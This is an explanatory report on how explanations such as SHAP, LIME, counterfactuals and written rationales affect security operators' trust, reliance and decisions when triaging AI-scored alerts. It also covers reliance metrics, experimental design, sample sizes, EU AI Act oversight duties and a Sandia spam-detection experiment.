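# Explanations for operators of AI-assisted security systems: effects on trust, bias and decision quality

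## What do security operators decide with AI, and what do explanations show them?

An AI-assisted security system looks for possible threats, and a human operator decides what to do about them. The operator might be a security analyst watching a company's network, a fraud analyst at a bank, a baggage screener, or an officer comparing a face with a passport photo. Many of these systems also display an explanation, which is information about why the AI gave its output. Explanations are meant to help operators follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

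Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) make such decisions all day. A SOC is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection from screening, and AI can do either. Detection turns raw activity on laptops, servers and networks into alerts, and screening sorts those alerts to find the ones worth a person's attention.

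### One alert, from detection to escalation

In an invented case, someone logs in to an accounts clerk's account at 2:10 a.m. from an internet address the account has never used. Twenty minutes later, the account sends six gigabytes of files to an outside storage service. Sensors on the network and the clerk's laptop record both events. A SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers records from the other tools, links the events and raises a single alert. A machine-learning model scores the alert 78 out of 100, and the tool passes alerts scoring above 50 to the analysts.

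That threshold matters because analysts cannot question a judgement they never see. In the workflow that Ndichu and colleagues describe, AI can suppress likely false alarms before anyone sees them, rank the remaining alerts, join related ones into a single incident and draft text for the analyst. If the model had scored the clerk's alert at 40, the mistake would have stayed hidden, however good the attached explanation was.

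At 78, the alert goes to a tier 1 analyst for triage, who decides whether to dismiss it, investigate it or pass it on. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) lists this tier's duties as validating alerts, assessing their severity and escalating them. Here the analyst mostly wants to know whether there is an ordinary reason for what happened. The clerk may be abroad, finishing the month's accounts from a hotel, or the IT department may have moved a backup. The travel calendar or a phone call might settle it, though a call at that hour could be disruptive.

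If no harmless explanation turns up, the alert goes to tier 2, where an incident responder works out whether somebody stole the password, which files were taken and whether the same intruder touched other accounts. Many teams also decide at this stage whether to lock the account, which would stop a thief but could also shut out a clerk who has done nothing wrong. Tier 3 analysts do forensic work, refine detection rules and hunt for threats that no alert has caught. One of them might search a year of records for the same address, or conclude that the rule behind the alert fires too often on travelling staff.

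Nearly all alerts ought to end at tier 1, because real attacks are so rare among them. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that base rate (the share of cases that are real threats), one alert in 10,000 is an attack. A model that catches that attack and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless alerts also produces about 100 false flags. About 99 per cent of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies 99 per cent of all alerts correctly. An analyst told only about its accuracy would rely on it heavily, but after a week of its flags might stop reading them.

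### Five kinds of explanation for the same alert

An explanation is supposed to help the analyst tell one flag from another. For the clerk's alert, it could take any of these forms.

| Kind of explanation | What the analyst might see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Suspicious, 78 out of 100 | Why the score is high |
| Feature attribution | Baseline 8; unfamiliar address +32; size of transfer +38 | Whether either fact has an innocent cause |
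| Counterfactual | From an address this account had used before, the same transfer would have scored below 50 | Who is behind the new address |
| Written rationale | The account logged in from a new location at night and then moved an unusual volume of data, which fits a stolen password | Whether these reasons had any part in the score |
| Linked evidence | The login and transfer records, the clerk's travel booking, and two similar past alerts: one a theft, one an employee abroad | How far the model used any of it, and what the tool failed to retrieve |

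The confidence score barely counts as an explanation, since it shows a degree of confidence but no reason for it. At the base rates just described, a score of 78 out of 100 almost certainly does not mean a 78 per cent chance of an attack, unless somebody has adjusted the scores to match real outcomes.

Feature attributions and counterfactuals describe the model. An analyst who learns that the address added 32 points to the score still does not know whose address it is. Linked evidence, such as the travel booking, describes the case and might answer that at once, but it reveals nothing about the model. A written rationale can describe the model, the case or neither, because fluent text may offer reasons that played no part in the score. Such text is low in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the AI's output. Language models now write many written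 rationales, which creates further problems.

In practice, the kinds of explanation overlap. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that learns from earlier investigations which context to show for a new alert, such as packet counts or the content of the traffic. The screen they designed for human users lays out evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending one, so the user has to reach the verdict. The evidence comes from SHAP, a feature-attribution method.

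### How LIME and SHAP produce an attribution

SHAP and LIME are the two common ways to compute a feature attribution for a model too complicated to read directly.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a model's output using only its inputs and outputs. LIME breaks an alert into parts a person can read, makes many copies with some parts switched off at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the error of g against the real model f, π is the weight given to nearness and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

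Those weights describe the model only near that alert. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even there, a faithful weighted sum may not exist. LIME's output is also uncertain because it works from a random sample of copies, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. Two runs on the same alert can produce somewhat different weights, and an analyst cannot see this from a single bar chart.

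Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), in which the contributions must add up exactly to the model's output:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is the baseline, the model's average score when nothing is known about the case, and each other term is one feature's contribution. To calculate the contributions, SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected score, and averages these changes over every possible order. The averaging rule comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive attribution meets three conditions at once: the contributions sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

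Suppose the clerk's alert has only two features, and the baseline score is 8. The unfamiliar address alone would raise the expected score to 20, and the large transfer alone to 26. Together they raise it to 78.

| Order in which SHAP adds the features | Address | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Address, then transfer | +12 | +58 |
| Transfer, then address | +52 | +18 |
| Average | +32 | +38 |

The sum 8 + 32 + 38 = 78 is exact, but it doesn't show the analyst that neither fact alone would have pushed the score past 50. The combination raised the alert, and SHAP split the combination's effect equally between two bars. A counterfactual shows more clearly that the alert needed both facts.

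Real models have far more than two features. One public intrusion dataset that Singh and colleagues used has 47, which makes about 141 trillion possible combinations. Software therefore samples the combinations or uses shortcuts that rely on the structure of one type of model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares these methods. Some of them assume that features vary independently, which fits network traffic poorly because packet and byte counts tend to rise together.

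Rastogi and colleagues illustrate what an analyst sees with a log line that records a failed password for the invalid user "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. LIME highlights "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin". SHAP gives high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the address. An experienced analyst would have picked out the same items unaided. Addresses beginning 192.168 belong to private networks, so the attempt probably came from inside the organisation. The analyst would have noticed this too, but the SHAP value for the address does not show it.

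### Trust, reliance and two meanings of bias

Trust is the operator's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the operator follows the AI's output or overrides it. Trust and reliance are often correlated, but an analyst can distrust a tool and still follow it because the queue is long. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. Researchers count both in several ways.

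Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust in the AI, or reliance on it, matches the AI's actual reliability. The match has to hold both overall and case by case. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguished trusting a model enough to deploy it from trusting a single prediction enough to act on it. An analyst who knows that one flag in a hundred is real has an accurate view of the tool overall, but may not know whether to act on a particular flag.

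Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, but even careful writers sometimes confuse it with trust. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) defines the term, as used in the EU's AI Act, as overtrust in AI outputs, while the Act itself refers to a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on them, which is a behavior. Rastogi and colleagues raise the concern, without presenting it as a finding, that an explanation poorly suited to the analyst could do harm. A tier 1 analyst might blindly trust an authoritative-looking explanation they only half understand, and a tier 3 expert might ignore the AI's advice because the explanation looks too simple.

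Model bias is systematic error in the model itself, regardless of what the operator does. One kind arises when a model learns misleading patterns from its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. Explanations showed that it relied on the word "Posting", which has no connection with either subject but appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism class. Intrusion data can cause the same problem, so Singh and colleagues removed the source and destination addresses from their datasets to prevent a model from becoming biased towards particular machines.

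Model bias can also mean unequal error rates between groups of people. If the training records contain few logins from one country, staff who work there may set off false alarms more often than their colleagues. A feature attribution can expose a misleading pattern in a single alert if the analyst recognises that the feature is irrelevant. Unequal error rates are much harder to see this way because they show up only across many decisions, and the attribution for any one decision may look sensible.

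Explanations are therefore meant to match operators' trust to the AI's reliability, reduce the influence of a biased model and improve decisions. Any of these can happen without the others. An analyst may learn that a tool is right about half the time on travelling staff and adjust their trust accordingly, but still be unable to tell whether it is right about the clerk. Another may notice that the model gives too much weight to one country and allow for that, but spend so long on each alert that a real theft further down the queue goes unread. A third may correctly clear the clerk from the travel booking without forming any view of the model. Measures of decision quality have to include correctness, time and the harm done by each kind of error, because in a SOC, missing a theft and locking out an innocent clerk do very different amounts of harm.

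### Why organisations provide explanations

Explanations are partly meant to encourage adoption. Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned that people who do not trust a model will not use it. Lundberg and Lee spoke of "appropriate" trust, and added that explanations help developers see how to improve a model. These aims can conflict, because any explanation that raises trust benefits a vendor who wants adoption, but it benefits the analyst only if the added trust is warranted.

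The law is another reason to explain AI decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview argues that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. The Act imposes demanding duties only on "high-risk" systems, including certain safety components of critical infrastructure, tools for managing workers and remote biometric identification. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output.

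According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account when interpreting output, but it does not prescribe a SHAP chart or any other form of explanation. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

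None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

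Many SOC tools may not be subject to the duties. Recital 55 of the Act, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example close to a SOC. A system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions is not high-risk if it serves only cybersecurity and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. But the guidelines are still a draft, and the exclusion covers only the critical-infrastructure category. A tool that also monitors how employees behave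 at work could still be high-risk under the employment category.

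## How can we tell whether an explanation helped?

Operators' ratings show whether they like a tool, but they are a poor guide to whether its explanations improved anyone's decisions. Asking for ratings is still the simplest method, and most researchers do it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed an AI at the right times, and 20 of them also collected ratings of things like trust, confidence and usefulness.

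### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

A trust questionnaire measures an operator's trust but not the AI's reliability, so it cannot show whether the two match. Suppose analysts rate their trust in an alert-scoring tool at 3 out of 5, and at 4 once the vendor adds explanations. The increase is probably good if the tool is right about nearly every alert, but if it is right about half of them, the explanations have misled the analysts.

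*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations raised participants' total score on a Trust in Automation questionnaire, which is a typical result. The participants used a system for Bayesian optimisation, a method of choosing which settings to try next, and the score rose whether they saw the system's reasoning as rules, as a visualisation or in ordinary language. But the questionnaire would show the same rise if the system did not deserve the extra trust.

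Researchers can measure calibration more closely by asking people how accurate they think the AI is and comparing their answers with its true accuracy. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) studied perceived accuracy with an image classifier in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. People who saw explanations that made little sense to a human underestimated the system's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. So how sensible an explanation looks can change people's opinion of a system even when the system's performance stays the same.

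An analyst can know a tool's overall accuracy exactly and still not know which alerts it gets wrong. Two analysts might both know that a tool is right on 80 per cent of alerts, and both follow it 80 per cent of the time. One follows it on exactly the alerts where it is right and makes no mistakes. The other picks at random which alerts to follow it on, and gets about 68 per cent of decisions right. A questionnaire about the tool would not reveal this difference.

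Asking people what they intend to do has a similar weakness, because they can mispredict their own behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions.

Some researchers test an explanation by asking people to predict the AI's output from it. Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that results on such substitute tasks did not predict results on real decisions.

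### Following and overriding the AI

Behaviour is a better source of evidence. If researchers know the true answer for each alert, they can sort every decision by whether the AI was right and whether the operator followed it.

In a hypothetical trial, operators give yes-or-no verdicts on 200 alerts, and the AI is right on 160 of them. They do this once without explanations and once with explanations, using a comparable set of alerts the second time.

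| | Operator follows the AI | Operator overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (160 alerts)** | Correct decision: 128 without explanations, 152 with | Under-reliance: 32 without, 8 with |
| **AI wrong (40 alerts)** | Over-reliance: 20 without, 32 with | Correct decision: 20 without, 8 with |

Of the 200 decisions, 148 (74 per cent) are correct without explanations and 160 (80 per cent) are correct with them. A vendor could truthfully advertise that explanations improved accuracy by six percentage points.

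But the operators have not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They now follow 80 per cent of its wrong outputs, up from 50 per cent. They gained 24 correct decisions by following more right outputs and lost 12 by following more wrong ones. Their accuracy rose only because right outputs were four times as common. At 80 per cent, it now equals what the AI would have scored with nobody checking it.

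Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that this can happen even when operators have no idea which outputs are right. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and operators follow a share *A* of its outputs at random, their expected accuracy is

(1 − a) + (2a − 1) × A

As long as the AI is right more than half the time, following it more often raises accuracy. In the invented trial, operators followed 74 per cent of outputs before the explanations and 92 per cent afterwards. If they had chosen at random which outputs to follow, their accuracy would have risen from 64.4 to 75.2 per cent. Their actual accuracy rose less, from 74 to 80 per cent. Their own judgement therefore added 9.6 points over random following before the explanations and 4.8 points afterwards.

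Explanations can reduce the share of correct decisions if the AI gets worse, as it might if attackers change their methods or the company installs unfamiliar software. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but operators still follow right outputs and override wrong ones at the same rates as before. Without explanations, they follow 80 of the 100 right outputs and override 50 of the 100 wrong ones, so 65 per cent of their decisions are correct. With explanations, they follow 95 right outputs but override only 20 wrong ones, so 57.5 per cent are correct. At these rates, explanations improve decisions only when the AI is right more than two times in three, and make them worse when it is right less often than that.

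Real operators might notice a decline in the AI's performance and become more careful. We can't learn whether they would from a trial run only while the AI is doing well, so a good test includes a period when it performs badly.

### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers usually say that reliance is appropriate when people follow the AI's right outputs and reject its wrong ones, but they disagree about how to measure it. The crudest measures are the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the AI, and the switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagreed with the AI change their minds. For numerical judgements, researchers also use the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats the switch fraction and the weight of advice as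 descriptions of how people rely on an AI, since neither depends on whether the advice was good. Agreement in the invented trial rose from 74 to 92 per cent, but we can't tell from that alone whether decisions got better or worse.

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates account for whether the AI was correct, but they are informative only when reported together. An explanation so confusing that operators ignore the AI would reduce over-reliance to zero. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance, so at least five reported the first without the second.

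These rates also count coincidence as reliance. An analyst who would have dismissed an alert anyway, and sees that the AI also dismisses it, has not relied on the AI. To exclude such cases, many researchers ask for a decision before the AI's output appears and another afterwards. They then calculate two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, define them this way:

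- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of people who switch to the AI's answer, among cases where their first decision was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share who keep their answer, among cases where their first decision was right and the AI was wrong.

Both measures would equal 1 for a perfect operator. In the earlier example, operators without explanations followed 20 wrong outputs. If they had already made the same mistake unaided on 12 of them, the AI misled them only 8 times. They would have started with the right answer on 28 alerts where the AI was wrong and kept it on 20, giving an RSR of 71 per cent, although over-reliance was 50 per cent by the simpler measure.

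Real data can look very different from the invented trial. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets covering medical images, fake news, online reviews and other tasks, with more than 41,000 decisions. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if the AI was wrong. Their reluctance to switch protected them from bad advice, but good advice was more common, so it lowered their accuracy overall.

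Schoeffer and colleagues note two problems with the two-step method: people may cling to their first answer, and many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI's output arrives. A SOC analyst, for example, normally sees the score with the alert. RAIR and RSR also discard every case in which the operator and the AI initially agree, including those where both are wrong. If an explanation shows an analyst that the AI dismissed an alert for a bad reason, and the analyst then reconsiders their own dismissal, neither measure captures that benefit.

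#### Ability to discriminate and willingness to follow

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell right advice from wrong advice and how willing they are to follow advice in general. The standard measure of the ability is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of right outputs followed) − z(share of wrong outputs followed)

The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Without explanations, the invented operators score z(0.80) − z(0.50), which is about 0.84. With explanations, they score z(0.95) − z(0.80), which is about 0.80. Their ability to discriminate is almost the same, and nearly all of the difference comes from their greater willingness to follow the AI. The calculation assumes that people's evidence follows bell-shaped curves of equal width, which may not be true for security alerts.

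Schoeffer and colleagues reach a similar verdict without that assumption. Their measure, Q, is where people's accuracy falls between the worst and best results possible for the number of outputs they followed. If an AI is 80 per cent accurate, operators who follow 74 per cent of its outputs can score from 54 to 94 per cent, and these operators scored 74. Operators who follow 92 per cent can score from 72 to 88, and these scored 80. Both scores are exactly halfway between the worst and best possible, so Q is 0.5 with and without explanations.

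#### Judging decisions by what the operator could have known

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on hindsight. If a tool is right 95 per cent of the time on a certain type of alert, an analyst who has no sign that this alert is different decides sensibly by following it. The usual definition still counts that decision as over-reliance if the tool turns out to be wrong. It can also produce a contradiction. A team that scores below the AI alone would have done better to follow it more, yet most of the team's errors may have come from accepting wrong outputs.

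Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose an analyst and an AI disagree on 40 alerts. Twenty concern servers, and the AI is right about 18 of those. The other 20 concern travelling staff, and the AI is right about only 6. An ideal analyst follows the AI on the server alerts, overrides it on the staff alerts and gets 32 right. An analyst who follows it on ten of each, chosen at random, gets 20 right on average. That analyst follows the AI as often as the ideal one, so the loss of 12 is all discrimination loss. An analyst who always follows the AI gets 24 right, and the loss of 8 is all reliance loss. Telling analysts the AI's overall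 accuracy would do little for the one who follows it at random, who needs to know which kinds of alert it often gets wrong.

This method is the soundest of those described here, because it doesn't penalise people for bad luck and it weights errors by how serious their consequences are. It is also the most demanding, because researchers need each person's own judgement and enough data to estimate how often the AI is right on each kind of case. Few SOCs keep records good enough for this.

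Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures to use. Ten of their 22 experiments used over- and under-reliance, ten used RAIR and RSR, and two used a framework for judging whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, and seven simulated the AI. We therefore know little about how the measures work with experienced professionals and a real tool.

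### Which groups to compare

A measure of reliance is useful only with something to compare it to. To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers need at least four groups of operators, all of whom see the case data. The first group sees nothing else, the second also sees the AI's output, the third sees the output and an explanation, and the fourth sees the output and a placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no useful reasons.

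| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Data alone against data and output | The effect of the AI's verdict or score |
| Output against output and explanation | The effect of adding the explanation, including the extra reading and the impression of rigour |
| Output against output and placebo | The effect of having something that looks like an explanation |
| Placebo against real explanation | The effect of what the explanation contains |

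If no group in a study sees the AI's output without an explanation, researchers can credit the explanation with improvements that came from the output. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) identifies this flaw in a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues. Five anaesthetists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall, either unaided or with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. They did better with the prediction and explanation, but none of them saw the prediction alone, so we can't tell how much the explanation helped.

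The placebo arm is necessary because people respond to the mere presence of a reason. Social psychologists have found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, 2019) tested this idea with an app that recommended food. Thirty people saw no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and the empty explanations appeared to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it supports including placebos but doesn't prove that content is irrelevant.

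A placebo has to be believable. The placebo for the clerk's late-night login might be a bar chart in the tool's usual style that gives the most weight to the seconds in the timestamp. An experienced analyst would see that this is nonsense and might start to doubt the AI's score too, which would make the real explanation look good by contrast. A chart of randomly chosen but ordinary features, such as browser version and laptop type, is harder to dismiss. Amarasinghe and colleagues used both kinds of placebo in their fraud experiment.

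People's expectations can also affect the comparison between data alone and data with an AI's output. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* (Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, 2024) describes research in which people performed better because they believed an AI was assisting them. Welsch, one of the researchers, concluded that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. If this is a concern, researchers can add a group that is told an AI is helping when it is not.

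Testing an explanation that brings in new facts requires one more control. Guo and colleagues note that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's output adds no information for an ideal decision-maker who has the same case data. A SHAP chart can therefore improve decisions only by helping people notice or combine the case data better. Linked evidence, such as the clerk's travel booking, may be new to the analyst, so the booking alone could account for any improvement in decisions. A fair test would give another group the same booking without suggesting that it explains the AI's score.

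Researchers can assign each operator to one condition or rotate operators through several. Rotation removes differences between people, but practice and fatigue may then look like effects of the explanation. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants labeled medical images with and without AI. In every AI trial, they recorded a decision before seeing the AI's output. Comparing these first decisions with those from the session without AI shows whether the procedure itself changed performance, and comparing them with the final decisions in the same trials shows the effect of seeing the output.

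It is also useful to compare explained advice with other uses of the same effort. Berger and colleagues tested a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. They calculated its results from existing decisions and did not run it live. The rule was more accurate than AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task, which is a lot of extra work for a team that already has too many alerts.

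### Rare threats and unequal mistakes

Accuracy alone is misleading when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, an analyst who dismisses everything is right 99 per cent of the time. A second analyst who catches 8 of the 10 attacks but wrongly escalates 99 of the 990 harmless alerts is right only 89.9 per cent of the time. An explanation that led the second analyst to dismiss every alert would therefore appear to improve decisions. Researchers should separately report the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless alerts escalated, and then weigh the two kinds of error.

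Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, show how to do the weighing. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, dismissing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

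They assumed that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which put the threshold at 1/11, or about 9 per cent. They tested the idea with fixed rules in place of analysts, so their results are no evidence of how people would respond.

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, dismissing all 1,000 alerts costs 10 × 10 = 100 units, which is less than the 20 + 99 = 119 units for the second analyst's two misses and 99 false alarms. If a miss costs a hundred times as much, dismissing everything costs 1,000 units and the second analyst's errors cost 299. The second analyst does better once the ratio exceeds about 12 to 1. The organisation has to choose the ratio based on what a breach and an hour of an analyst's time would cost, and researchers should set it before they see the results.

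Amarasinghe and colleagues took this approach in fraud review, scoring analysts on the revenue their mistakes would lose and on their speed.

An experiment with a realistic base rate may contain too few attacks to show whether explanations help analysts catch them. If 1 per cent of alerts are attacks, 900 decisions include only nine. Researchers therefore often add attacks, sometimes until they make up half the cases. They can still use the measured error rates to estimate results at the true base rate. But analysts may search harder when every second alert is an attack than when they find one a month, and no calculation can reliably correct for that.

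### How many analysts a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in correct decisions from 80 to 85 per cent. They accept the usual 5 per cent risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect if it exists. The number of independent decisions needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

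The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk, and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. If each analyst judges 50 alerts, 18 analysts per arm would seem enough.

That would be a mistake, because decisions by the same analyst are not independent. A skilled analyst gets many of them right and a careless one gets many wrong. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 for no more alike than anybody else's to 1 for identical. When each analyst makes *m* decisions and the correlation is ρ, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

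1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each analyst makes 50 decisions and the correlation is only 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The study now needs about 3,100 decisions per arm, which takes about 62 analysts, or more than 120 for two arms. Few organisations employ that many. Giving each analyst more alerts helps little. At 200 alerts each, the study would still need about 50 analysts per arm, and no number of alerts would reduce that below about 45.

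Rotating analysts through the arms of a study can reduce the number of analysts it needs, because each person's results in one arm can be compared with their own results in another. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three fraud analysts, so they randomly assigned transactions to the arms instead of people. This design can show how explanations affected those three analysts, but it is weak evidence about anyone else.

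Measuring reliance takes still more data than measuring accuracy, because over-reliance can occur only when the AI is wrong. Detecting a rise in over-reliance from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 385 wrong outputs per arm. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time makes that many mistakes in about 1,900 outputs. These figures don't allow for clustering. RSR uses an even smaller share of the outputs, because the operator must also have started with the right answer. In the data that Berger and colleagues combined, that happened in 13 per cent of cases.

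A small study can therefore miss an effect that would be valuable in practice. With 12 analysts per arm, 50 alerts each and the same correlation of 0.05, researchers could reliably detect an improvement only if accuracy rose from 80 per cent to about 90 per cent. Even if they found no significant difference, the explanations might have prevented a quarter of the analysts' mistakes.

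## Do explanations improve security analysts' decisions in controlled studies?

Controlled studies have produced no good evidence that adding an explanation to an AI's verdict improves security analysts' decisions. Of the five main experiments, only one compared the same verdict with and without an explanation. Its participants were members of the public judging spam, and explanations made no difference to their overall accuracy. The largest experiment with professional analysts gave them a verdict and a rationale together, so we can't tell what the rationale added. The other three gave everyone explanations and varied something else, such as the format or the evidence on the screen.

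### The same verdict with and without an explanation

Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Sage Advice*, made the comparison at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They wanted to help a team that checks suspicious emails by hand, but first tested the explanations on 200 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person judged 80 emails, half of them spam.

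Participants saw each email's sender and subject line, whether it had a link, attachment or photo, and a model's verdict of "spam" or "not spam", but not the email's text. A fifth of the emails came with no explanation. The rest came with SHAP values for three or seven features, such as spelling errors or an urgent tone, in either a graph or a table. Everyone used all five displays, and each email appeared in different displays for different people. One group used a model that was right on half the emails, and the other used one that was right on 88 per cent.

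*SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021), the final report of the Sandia project, gives the share of correct decisions for each display.

| Display | With the 50% accurate model | With the 88% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57% | 73% |
| Three features, graph | 57% | 74% |
| Three features, table | 57% | 74% |
| Seven features, graph | 57% | 72% |
| Seven features, table | 58% | 74% |

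This null result is more informative than most, because the experiment would probably have detected an improvement of five percentage points if about half the participants saw each model. It found no improvement even though the explanations mentioned details, such as spelling errors, that participants couldn't check for themselves. Explanations in a SOC would often lack that advantage.

The most likely reason for the result is that people barely read the explanations. They took about 3.8 seconds to reach a correct decision with the verdict alone and 4.2 seconds with the seven-feature table. The extra 0.4 seconds is hardly enough time to read seven feature names.

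Participants mostly agreed with the model, whatever it showed them, and followed about three-quarters of its verdicts. They followed the model that was right half the time about as often as the more accurate one. Average trust scores for the two models were also almost identical, at 29.4 and 29.2 out of 40. People with low trust scores decided more slowly but followed the model about as often as everyone else. Nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, so they had little chance to discover which model they had.

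When the model was 88 per cent accurate, participants would have been right about 69 per cent of the time if they had accepted a random three-quarters of its verdicts and rejected the rest. They were right about 73 per cent of the time, so their own judgement added roughly four points. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have been right 88 per cent of the time.

#### More missed spam with explanations

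When the 88 per cent model wrongly passed a spam email as harmless, people were most likely to catch the mistake if they saw the verdict alone. They were significantly less likely to catch it with three of the four explanation displays, a difference that the overall averages don't show. (The text and a figure caption disagree about which three-feature display was the exception.) In a SOC, the same effect would mean that analysts missed more attacks when they saw these explanations.

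The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each person saw only one such email per display, and the pattern did not appear with the less accurate model. Stites and colleagues also had to create the model's mistakes by reversing its verdict on emails it had classified correctly, leaving the feature values unchanged. A false "not spam" verdict therefore came with an explanation of why the model had classified the email as spam, and a careful reader might have spotted the mismatch. A real mistake might be harder to catch because its explanation would fit the verdict.

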